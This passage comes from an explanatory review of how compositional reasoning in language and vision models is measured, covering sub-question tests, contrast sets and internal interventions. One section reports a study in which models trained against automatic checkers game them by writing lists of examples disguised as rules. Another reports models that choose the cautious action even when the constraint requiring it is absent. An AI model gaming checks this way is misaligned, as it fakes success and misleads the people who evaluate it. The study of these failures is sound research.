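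Strict scoring accepts only an exact match, so "1986 to 2013" is wrong if the reference answer is "from 1986 to 2013". The looser rule measures the word overlap between the two answers with F1, and accepts an answer if F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one answer contains the other. The failure rates recomputed from the looser figures are 48.9%, 38.4% and 38.9%, which is 11–12 points lower. Strict scoring therefore accounts for a substantial share of the failures, but not most of them. Even the looser rule is sometimes too strict. It would reject "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc.", which the researchers themselves give as an example of an acceptable answer.

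For DFGN, the share of all items with a correct whole answer but a failed part barely fell under the looser rule, from 35.1% to 34.8%. Some items left this group because a part now counted as right, while others entered it because the whole answer now counted as right. The failure rate fell mainly because many more items had all three answers right.

The eight classes also show whether answering the whole question correctly depended on knowing the link. The next table covers only items with a correct answer to the second sub-question, again with strict scoring first.

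| System | Whole right when the first step is right (%) | Whole right when the first step is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 82.4 / 89.6 | 83.6 / 84.1 |
| DecompRC | 91.3 / 92.2 | 84.9 / 90.1 |
| CogQA | 88.1 / 90.1 | 75.1 / 74.7 |

Identifying the link made little difference for DFGN and DecompRC, but somewhat more for CogQA. This fits the researchers' explanation that the systems often matched words in the second half of the question to words near the answer.

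But that explanation doesn't cover failures on the second sub-question, which occurred in 16–30% of the correctly answered items under strict scoring. This sub-question has the same answer as the full question and supplies the link between the two parts, so word matching should work at least as well on it. Unfamiliar wording is a more likely cause, since HotpotQA's questions are longer and more complicated than the sub-questions. Asking each sub-question in several wordings would have tested this.

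HotpotQA also lets people skip the first step. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, withheld the paragraph with the link and gave people the remaining nine. Their F1 on 200 questions was 82, compared with 87 for a second group who had all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions to find out why one step was often enough:

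- 27 did require both steps.
- 35 had only one plausible candidate in the paragraphs. One question asks what government position an actress held and identifies her by a film role, but only one actress in the paragraphs had held such a position.
- 26 contained redundant information. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
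- 8 were one-step questions from the start.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Ignoring the remark about shipbuilding is a valid route because the answer will be right whatever the other paragraphs contain, whereas ignoring the actress's film role is a shortcut that fails if someone adds a paragraph about another actress in government. Tang and colleagues' annotator couldn't have reliably detected the second kind of question, because the annotator saw only the two relevant paragraphs and not the other eight.

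Effective distractors are hard to find. Min and colleagues chose new ones to mislead a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately, and its F1 fell from 67 to 47. After retraining with similar distractors, the model's F1 recovered to 60, even though it still did not combine paragraphs.

### Questions that need both documents

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, used a stricter filter, discarding every question that their models could answer without all the intended documents. They kept 803 two-step questions and 509 longer ones from Tang and colleagues' items and a second dataset, MuSiQue. They translated these from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, then gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, only the documents it needed.

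Gemma was given the sub-questions for the HotpotQA items. The table shows the percentage of correctly answered two-step questions for which Gemma failed a sub-question. The first figure is for questions whose documents were all in the question's language, and the second is for questions with at least one document in another language.

| Failed sub-question | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
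|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 7 / 12 | 19 / 23 | 12 / 15 | 10 / 25 | 16 / 33 |
| Second only | 2 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Both | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

In English, the total is 12%, far below the 38–60% found in 2020. Both the model and the selection of questions changed, so the comparison can't show how much the filter contributed.

Meng and colleagues tested whether Gemma had used the first document by removing words from the input and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They added up the effects for each document. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total. In most language combinations, its share was higher when Gemma had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly.

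Gemma used the first document, although it failed to name the link when asked. The shortcut that Tang and colleagues describe finds the answer in the second paragraph without using the first, so Gemma's result is a strong reason not to assume that answers in the shortcut cell come from shortcuts. Gemma may have represented the link in a form that helped it answer the whole question but not the sub-question.

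Scoring may also explain some of the failures. The link is usually a name, and a correct name in the wrong language or script can count as wrong. Meng and colleagues found that mixing languages made Gemma answer whole questions in the wrong language more often when the questions were in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. They don't report the same analysis for the sub-questions, so the 33% for Chinese could include some correct names that were counted as wrong.

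The attribution figures show that the first document influenced the answer, but a document can do that through a few stray words. Meng and colleagues therefore inserted extra documents between the two relevant ones in the items with a failed sub-question. Documents on a similar topic to the first lowered Gemma's score more than unrelated ones did, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Gemma evidently depended on telling the right first document from similar ones. But the same distractors would also mislead a model that only roughly matched the question's topic to the document's, so the test doesn't prove that Gemma worked out the link. Reversing the order of the two documents also lowered its score, which suggests that whatever method it used was fragile.

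Questions that a model answers from memory need another kind of filter, because there are no documents to withhold. If the first name in a question and the final answer often appear together in training text, a model can learn to associate them without knowing how they are connected. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced SOCRATES, a set of two-step questions that excludes such pairs and other potential shortcuts. Models could still answer some of these questions without writing out the steps, but their success varied greatly with the type of question. They did much better when they wrote the steps down. A correct answer on SOCRATES is therefore better evidence that the model combined two facts than a correct answer on an unfiltered set.

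### Measures for images and video

Research on images and video uses similar tests, but the percentages have different denominators. *SOrT-ing VQA Models* (Dharur, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) paired each main question about a photo, such as "Was this taken in the daytime?", with each of its simpler sub-questions, such as "Is the sky bright?", and sorted all the pairs into four quadrants. The Pythia model answered both questions correctly in 50.6% of pairs, only the main question in 19.9%, only the sub-question in 17.2%, and neither in 12.4%.

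Their consistency measure uses only pairs with a correct main answer, so Pythia scored 50.6 / (50.6 + 19.9), or 71.8%. This looks much better than the results of Tang and colleagues, but it counts pairs rather than questions. If failures were independent, a correctly answered question with three sub-questions would have at least one failed sub-question 63% of the time.

Dharur and colleagues trained Pythia to rely on similar internal features for a main question and its sub-questions, which raised consistency to 78.4%. However, accuracy on sub-questions rose even more where the main answer was wrong, from 58.1% to 67.1%. The model had become better at sub-questions in general, and these figures are no evidence that its main answers depended on them more closely. Some sub-questions also aren't strictly necessary for answering the main question. For example, a model could recognise daytime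 from the shadows without judging the sky.

Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, used a program to break 2.3 million questions about videos into simpler ones. Their "right for the wrong reasons" score is a model's accuracy on the original question when it gets at least one immediate sub-question wrong. "Compositional accuracy" is its accuracy when it gets all of them right. A model called HCRN scored 46.2% on the first measure and 74.6% on the second. The 46.2% is a share of all the questions where HCRN got a sub-question wrong, not a share of its correct answers.

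A model that guesses on yes/no questions would score about 50% whether or not it got every part right. HCRN scored close to this on questions asking whether two things are the same, with 51.7% when a part was wrong and 47.7% when every part was right. Splitting results by the correct answer can reveal another kind of guessing. When asked whether a relation such as touching occurs in the video, a model called HME was right on 99% of the items whose answer was "no" and 3% of those whose answer was "yes".

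Wrong labels also raise the "right for the wrong reasons" score. Human checkers rejected about 15.6% of the answers in a sample of the dataset. If label errors occur independently at that rate, a perfect model answering a question with two sub-questions would appear to fail at least one of them 29% of the time. In 84% of those cases, its answer to the whole question would still match the label, so its score would be 84%.

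Gandhi and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers contradict each other, which requires no labels. For example, the answer that a person is touching something contradicts the answer that there is no person. But consistent answers can all be wrong. For all three models tested, consistency had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.21 to −0.53), most negative for HME, the model with the strong bias towards "no".

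A newer test, from *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay et al., 2026), compares accuracy on parts and wholes directly. Models choose between the correct caption for an image and versions with one detail changed. For "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room", one wrong version replaces the sofa with a chair. The models also judge each detail separately, in short captions with the same changes. The "integration gap" is the percentage of captions for which a model gets every part right minus the percentage for which it gets the whole right.

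Captions where the model gets both the whole and the parts right cancel out in this subtraction, so the gap equals the "parts only" cell minus the shortcut cell. The gap can be near zero even if both cells are large. OpenCLIP, a standard image-text model, had gaps of 0.8 to 17.6 points, depending on the type of caption. CE-CLIP, which was trained on slightly altered captions, had gaps of −5.0 to −20.3 points. On the type of caption with the −20.3-point gap, CE-CLIP must have got the whole right and a part wrong at least 20% of the time.

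The researchers suggest that the full caption gave CE-CLIP useful context, but guessing also succeeds more often on the full-caption task. With five details, a model that guesses picks the right caption out of six 17% of the time but gets all five two-way choices right only 3% of the time. Its gap would be about −14 points even if it recognised nothing. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy on wholes than on parts, for questions that join several conditions, but the extra conditions may make the answer easier to find.

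The next table shows how much the choice of measure matters by applying each one to the same DFGN answers from 2020, under strict scoring. The last two measures concern the "parts only" cell.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | DFGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut cell | whole right, a part wrong | all questions | 35.1% |
| Failure rate | whole right, a part wrong | questions with the whole right | 60.4% |
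| "Right for the wrong reasons" | whole right, a part wrong | questions with a part wrong | 48.7% |
| Consistency | pairs with both answers right | pairs with the whole right | 63.3% |
| Compositional accuracy | whole right, all parts right | questions with all parts right | 82.4% |
| Integration gap | questions with all parts right, minus those with the whole right | all questions | −30.2 points |
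| Compositionality gap | whole wrong, all parts right | questions with all parts right | 17.6% |
| Compositional failure ratio | whole wrong, all parts right | questions with the whole wrong | 11.7% |

### Right parts, wrong whole

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2023 to measure how often language models fail a combined question after answering all its parts correctly. Meng and colleagues' compositional failure ratio counts the same cases but divides by all wrong answers to the whole question. Their headline figure of up to 18% for Gemma is therefore a share of its wrong answers, not the rate at which it failed to combine facts it knew.

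Small models answering from memory can do much worse on two-step questions than on the single steps. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. They answered 19 or 20 of the single steps correctly but only 11–14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With 20 questions, a score of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 81%.

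A model can reliably answer questions about individual facts and still fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as when a certain person's friend was born. For a held-out group of people, baseline models answered 97% of the single-step questions correctly but almost always failed to combine two facts, even when they got both facts right on their own.

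Writing out the steps often helps. In Yu and colleagues' test of historical facts, Qwen3-8B's failure rate without extended reasoning rose from 57% with about four known facts to 92% with about eight. With reasoning, the rate stayed between 19% and 29%, and the model solved 23 of its 32 earlier failures. Most of these failures therefore came from too little room to work out the answer, not from a permanent inability to combine the facts.

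Prompting a model to work through the parts does not help equally in every case. Telling Gemma to think step by step only partly reduced the failures that Meng and colleagues found. When they supplied the sub-questions in order, Gemma's F1 on these items rose from 7% to 40%. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) asked four audio-language models to identify a segment of a recording, recover the question in it and answer that question. Telling the models to follow these steps improved all four on factual questions, by 2–15 points, but made two worse at mathematics.

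Scoring errors can also put items in the wrong cell. An item can end up in the shortcut cell if the scorer rejects a correct answer to a part, or in "parts only" if it rejects a correct answer to the whole. One audio model appeared to gain 42 points in mathematics, but mainly because it put more of its answers inside the required tags. When a language model extracted the answers instead, the audio model's score hardly changed. Yu and colleagues read 251 apparent failures to combine facts and classed 70 (28%) as scoring or format problems.

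*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar share in mathematics. Each model solved every intermediate step but not the whole problem in 33–48% of problem families (groups of related problems). A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22–29% of these cases to grading or format errors. Removing them left 24–37% of all families, so most of the gap remained. But a later check found wrong or defective reference answers in five of 18 families that the researchers had confirmed as genuine failures.

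### Wrong steps, right answer

A model that writes out its reasoning shows its answers to the parts without being given separate sub-questions. These steps can also be wrong when the final answer is right. *Faith and Fate* (2023) treats a calculation as a network of steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones, and distinguishes three kinds of error:

- A **local error** is a wrong calculation from correct earlier results.
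- A **propagation error** is a correct calculation from wrong earlier results.
- A **restoration error** is a correct result that doesn't follow from the calculation before it.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example that fits the third definition. Asked for 15% of 80, a model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so 12 can't have come from the calculation the model wrote. The model may have memorised the answer or computed it in some other way.

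In 2023, *Faith and Fate* tested models on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a combination of lengths they hadn't trained on. Of the correct answers, 82.3% had at least one error in the steps. The researchers took this as a sign of memorisation.

Later measurements vary widely. Advani tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and HotpotQA questions, and classed 50–69% of their correct answers as having flawed reasoning. Three language models scored each step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed and 0 for wrong, and a solution with an average below 0.8 counted as flawed. By this rule, one wrong step makes a four-step solution flawed (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.8). The judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.66), but agreement doesn't show that their scores were correct.

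In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a model judge flagged 15 steps within correct answers, but an expert found errors in only seven of them. The sample is small and the task is different, so this result can't be used to correct Advani's figures, but it is a good reason to have people check some of the flags.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had human annotators check 437 solutions by ten models. Of the solutions with at least one step that the source text didn't support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This is a share of flawed solutions, whereas Advani's figure is a share of correct answers. It may not be typical, because Pham and colleagues chose solutions on which model judges had disagreed. An unsupported step can also still be true, since facts from outside the text count as unsupported.

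More capable models made far fewer serious errors of this kind. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. Pham and colleagues' measure, the share of flawed solutions that end in a correct answer, was 22% (24 of 107).

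Most of the 24 errors had no effect on the argument for the answer. Eight were in an exploratory attempt or were corrected later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra too small to change the result. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that it lowers the frequency, but the reason it gave was a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. Counting all 24 errors as evidence of lucky answers would have given a figure twelve times too high.

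The reference answers need checking too. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that reasons its way to the correct answer will appear to have failed to combine correct steps.

Model judges can also be less reliable if they know the expected answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Knowing the answer raised the share of solutions with wrong final answers that they flagged by 30 percentage points. It didn't help with the 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step, where the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). When the researchers presented a solution's wrong final answer as correct, seven of the models flagged 66 points fewer of the wrong-answer solutions than when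 they had the true answer. A tester who wants a model to check the reasoning should therefore withhold the reference answer.

Even a perfect check of the steps would not show whether they produced the answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness, where the source text supports a step, from process faithfulness, where a step reflects how the model reached its decision. A model's steps can have either without the other. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that writing out steps often helps a model find the answer, but they don't establish that the model used the written steps in any particular case. A wrong step may have played no part in a correct answer, and a model may write a flawless derivation for an answer it reached another way.

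## Changing one part to see whether the answer follows

A model that answers every sub-question correctly may still answer the whole question without using the parts. A tester can check this by changing one part. If the model uses that part, its answer should change exactly as the composition rule requires, and should stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

The table below applies this test to the man and his dog, with four imaginary models. The first follows the rule, and the second always answers "neutral". The third uses a loose form of word overlap, answering "entailment" if at least four fifths of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, ignoring verb endings, and "neutral" otherwise. The fourth gives the verb's own label and ignores everything else.

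| Premise | Hypothesis | Rule | Always neutral | Word overlap | Verb only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man tries to catch his dog | A man catches his pet | neutral | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| A man manages to catch his dog | A man catches his pet | entailment | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| A man fails to catch his dog | A man catches his pet | contradiction | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
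| A man tries to catch his dog | A man catches his hat | neutral | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| A man manages to catch his dog | A man catches his hat | neutral | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| A man manages to catch his dog | A guy catches his pet | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| A man fails to catch his dog | A man lets his dog get away | entailment | neutral | neutral | contradiction |

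Changing the verb exposes the second and third models, because their answers stay the same. The verb-only model passes all three of those rows, so the tester has to change the ordinary part to expose it. Replacing "pet" with "hat" doesn't help after "tries", where the answer is neutral either way, but it does after "manages", where the rule predicts a change from entailment to neutral. The irrelevant edit, in the row with "guy", should not change the answer, but it lowers the overlap enough to change the third model's answer.

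People need to label edited items again. Readers who assume that both sentences describe one event might call the pair with "manages" and "hat" a contradiction. A network that had flipped the signs of both parts would pass every row, so this test doesn't replace separate questions about the parts.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual rewriting

HANS and the rewritten SNLI premises of Srikanth and Rudinger use edits of this kind. Two projects from 2019 and 2020 made such edits a general method.

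*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used SNLI pairs in which people had rewritten either the premise or the hypothesis to fit a different label. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original test items, 74.3% on those with a rewritten hypothesis and 54.3% on those with a rewritten premise. Annotation artefacts would explain why accuracy fell further when the premise was rewritten. The unchanged hypothesis still contains cues to the old label, whereas someone who rewrites the hypothesis may add cues to the new one.

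A model trained on 8,300 pairs, some original and some rewritten, scored 64.6% on rewritten premises, ten points more than the model trained on 500,000 original pairs. On original items, the model trained on the mixture scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on 8,300 original pairs. The hypothesis alone was also less useful for predicting the label in the mixture. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69% on SNLI but only 44% after retraining on the mixture.

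Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that dataset builders make small edits to their own test items without looking at any model's output. These edits usually change the correct answer. The original item and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. The table shows four of their ten datasets. The scores are accuracy, except for DROP (F1) and parsing (the share of phrases attached to the right word).

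| Dataset | Task | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Whole set right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Answer numerical questions about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing | Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

People scored 93.9% on edited IMDb reviews and 94.3% on the originals, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. But on the edited version of Quoref, a reading dataset, their score fell by almost seven points.

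The last column is hard to compare across datasets, because more edits per original give a model more chances to fail. But IMDb and parsing both have one edit per original. If errors on the original and the edit were unrelated, the model would get both right about 79% of the time on IMDb and 30% on parsing. The IMDb result is close to 79%, but the parsing result is far below 30%, so the parser tended to be right on one version and wrong on the other, as it would if it gave the same answer to both.

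Gardner and colleagues reached the same diagnosis from the sentences themselves. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser mostly had a fixed preference for one word or the other and ignored the rest of the phrase.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" notes that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure proves that the model departs from the correct rule near that item, but passing doesn't confirm that it follows the rule there, because the set includes only the variants someone wrote.

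### Removing a constraint that nobody stated

A part of a problem can be unstated. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from a question that spread online in February 2026: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. An answer of "drive" may reflect this requirement or a general preference for driving. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash separates the two explanations, because the car is no longer needed but a model that just favours driving would still recommend it.

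Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios in two versions. In one, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting action. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by changing a couch to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better action. Li and colleagues then measured

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, and p_R is the share that choose the same action when it doesn't. A model that always plays safe has a perfect p_A but an S of 0. The table shows four of the ten models, which they tested in July 2026 versions.

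| | Constraint applies, p_A | Constraint removed, p_R | Selectivity, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten on the usual measure, p_A, but fourth on selectivity. In 19 scenarios, it mostly chose the cautious action in both versions. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were also used to select the scenarios.

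The study also includes edits that should not change the answer. Adding a clause about the colour of the couch's cover shifted the models' choices by at most 2.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive". Someone who needs the car washed should drive at any distance, but every model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, along a curve much like the one for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance does matter. The need to bring the car only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B answered the original question correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

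These models were therefore sensitive to the constraint without applying the right rule. They weighed it against distance, when it alone should have determined the answer. Testing the edit at only one distance could have missed this, since a large enough shift changes the answer from "walk" to "drive" just as the correct rule would.

Paired items also need careful grading. GPT-5.4, used as the grader, marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong when its instructions mentioned the constraint. With instructions that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors on 480 responses.

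### Renaming the objects and keeping the structure

Some tasks ask a model to write a general rule, which a program then checks against examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that some models passed the check without writing a rule. In a simple version of the task, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east. But a model can write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", and a program that only compares the output with the examples will accept it.

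To detect this, the researchers rename the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, and leave everything else, including colours and directions, unchanged. They then check the model's original output against the renamed problem. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it names train0, which no longer exists. An output that is correct for the original problem but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

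GPT-5 produced four shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule only 3% of the time, but the simple checker would have scored it at about 77%. Some outputs disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

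Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores a model's answers. The eight models that they believe had no such training produced no shortcuts. However, they are presuming how the closed models were trained, and two OLMo models that did have such training produced no shortcuts either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the simple checker and the other with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the simple checker, the reward from that checker rose above the reward under renaming after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

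Renaming detects only answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train happened to have both a red car and a short car, a rule based on the wrong feature would still pass the test, because renaming doesn't change colours or lengths. A tester would have to add a train with a long red car to tell the two rules apart.

### Copying an internal state from one input to another

Editing the input can show that an answer depends on a word, but not what the model computed from that word. A tester with access to the model's internal states can change the part there instead, and the standard method for this is the interchange intervention. Suppose the tester suspects that a vector at location L inside the model stores the verb's label.

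1. Run the model on a base input, such as "A man manages to catch his dog" with "A man catches his pet". The correct answer is entailment.
2. Run it on a source input, such as "A man fails to catch his dog" with "A man catches his hat". The correct answer is neutral. Save the vector at L.
3. Run the base input again, but replace its vector at L with the saved one.
4. Compare the new output with the rule's prediction. The verb's label now comes from the source (−1) and the ordinary part still comes from the base (+1), so the output should be (−1) × (+1) = −1, or contradiction.

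Neither input has this answer by itself. If L stored the source's final answer, the output would be neutral, and if L played no role, it would remain entailment. So "contradiction" is good evidence that the model stores the verb's label at L and combines it with the other part. In general, the test is whether

model output after the swap = v(source) × n(base)

for every pair of inputs, where *v* and *n* are the labels of the verb part and the ordinary part.

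Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this method to a simpler composition rule in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. Flowers are plants, so holding flowers entails holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 such pairs, 1,202 of them with "not". They made each pair by replacing one noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one.

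BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the sentence pairs without "not" and 2.2% on those with it. It had learned the relations between the nouns but ignored the negation almost completely. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, which left the model little to learn from, but adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference.

The researchers then trained BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others that used different nouns. It scored 90.0%, and its SNLI accuracy hardly fell. They thought this was only weak evidence that BERT computed the relation between the nouns and then reversed it, because success on such a test isn't formally connected to any particular internal structure.

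They considered 36 locations inside the model, at 12 layers above each of three tokens. They first trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the relation between the nouns at 34 locations. They then chose the most promising location, in the third layer above the hypothesis's changed noun, and swapped vectors there for every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in all. A vector from an example with the opposite noun relation should reverse the answer, and one from an example with the same relation should leave it unchanged.

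They searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the output at random, even one group larger than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. The largest group covers under 4% of the dataset, but this isn't a success rate, because a single wrong result disqualifies a pair of examples and a group of 98 requires more than 9,000 correct swaps. The search was also incomplete and covered only one location. The paper's conclusion that BERT "partially" contains the rule fits the evidence.

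In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) extended the method to MQNLI, an artificial dataset whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "Every baker eats no bread". On the dataset's hardest test, BERT scored 88.5% and a simpler network, a BiLSTM, scored 46.3%. For each phrase, the researchers swapped vectors between all pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. They counted a group of examples only if at least one swap within it should have changed the answer, because otherwise a location with no effect could have passed.

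For almost every kind of phrase, the rule explained BERT's behaviour on a substantial group of examples and the BiLSTM's on a much smaller one. The probes were again less selective than the swaps. They found information about the relation between the two object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", almost everywhere, but only a few locations used it as the rule requires. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed training BERT until swapping these phrase relations has the effect the rule predicts, on the hypothesis that it would then solve MQNLI perfectly.

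### Newer work on internal parts

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, applied similar swaps to individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. They used pairs such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first sentence is complete, but the second needs an object such as "her". In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same few heads carried the information about "who" across seven constructions of this kind. For words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negation or a similar trigger, they found no mechanism common to all constructions.

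They then varied the strength of heads of this kind in another small model, Gemma 3 1B, and tested it on HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed so that word overlap doesn't predict the answer. The model's accuracy was 51.6% when they multiplied the heads' output by 0.8, 52.3% when they left it unchanged, 53.5% at 1.2, and 54.9% at 1.5. The steady trend suggests that the heads affect the task, but the gain is small and all four scores are close to chance. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the two halves of HANS or the effect of amplifying other heads, so a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment" could also explain the gain.

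In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal states to predict which combinations of concepts it will fail on. A model represents each concept roughly as a direction in its internal states. If the directions for two concepts are nearly at right angles, the model can keep the concepts apart, but if the directions are close, the concepts may interfere with each other. The researchers measured the angles using inputs that contain each concept separately. Models made more errors on combined problems when the angles were smaller, in tests with an artificial command language, two-step questions and factual questions in several languages. These measurements could help testers choose which held-out combinations to try first, but the correlation doesn't establish that closeness causes the errors.

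### How edits and interventions can mislead

An edit can change more than the tester intended. A model may answer "contradiction" just because it associates that label with the word "fails", so the first table includes a row where "fails" leads to entailment. Rewritten text may also have a recognisable style. One check is to train classifiers to tell rewritten items from originals, as *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* did.

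Klein (2026) measured such side effects in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. A language model edited product reviews to add or remove a negation without changing the opinion, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". The same model and a second one then judged the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. Even so, language models that later read the accepted edits found that 12–22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. Klein therefore made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. If a placebo changes the answer as much as the edit of interest, the effect probably comes from editing itself.

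The same study shows why a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what it measures. Suppose one probe outputs T, which is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and another outputs T + 0.5 × N, where N is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service, and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both probes separate the two groups perfectly, but only the first measures service alone. Klein trained probes of Qwen2.5-7B on reviews where food and service usually received the same verdict, and found this problem in them. Among equally accurate probes, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the distance between the scores for good and bad service.

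A model may also not use information that a probe measures correctly. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues in which a small transformer had to recombine hidden variables. A probe could read the variables from the model's internal states, but on unfamiliar combinations the model didn't use them and failed.

Interventions avoid this problem, but copying a vector from one sentence into another or multiplying a head's output by 1.5 can create an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. If the output is then wrong, the vector may not contain the part, or the model may be unable to process the unusual state. Swapping vectors between inputs with the same part label is a useful control because it disturbs the model without changing the part. If these swaps also change the answer, the disturbance is probably responsible.

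Methods that learn where to intervene can also fit their training examples too closely. Kumon and Yanaka tested one such method, distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to swap instead of copying a whole vector. Its results did not carry over to sentences with new vocabulary and templates, while the results from copying whole vectors did.

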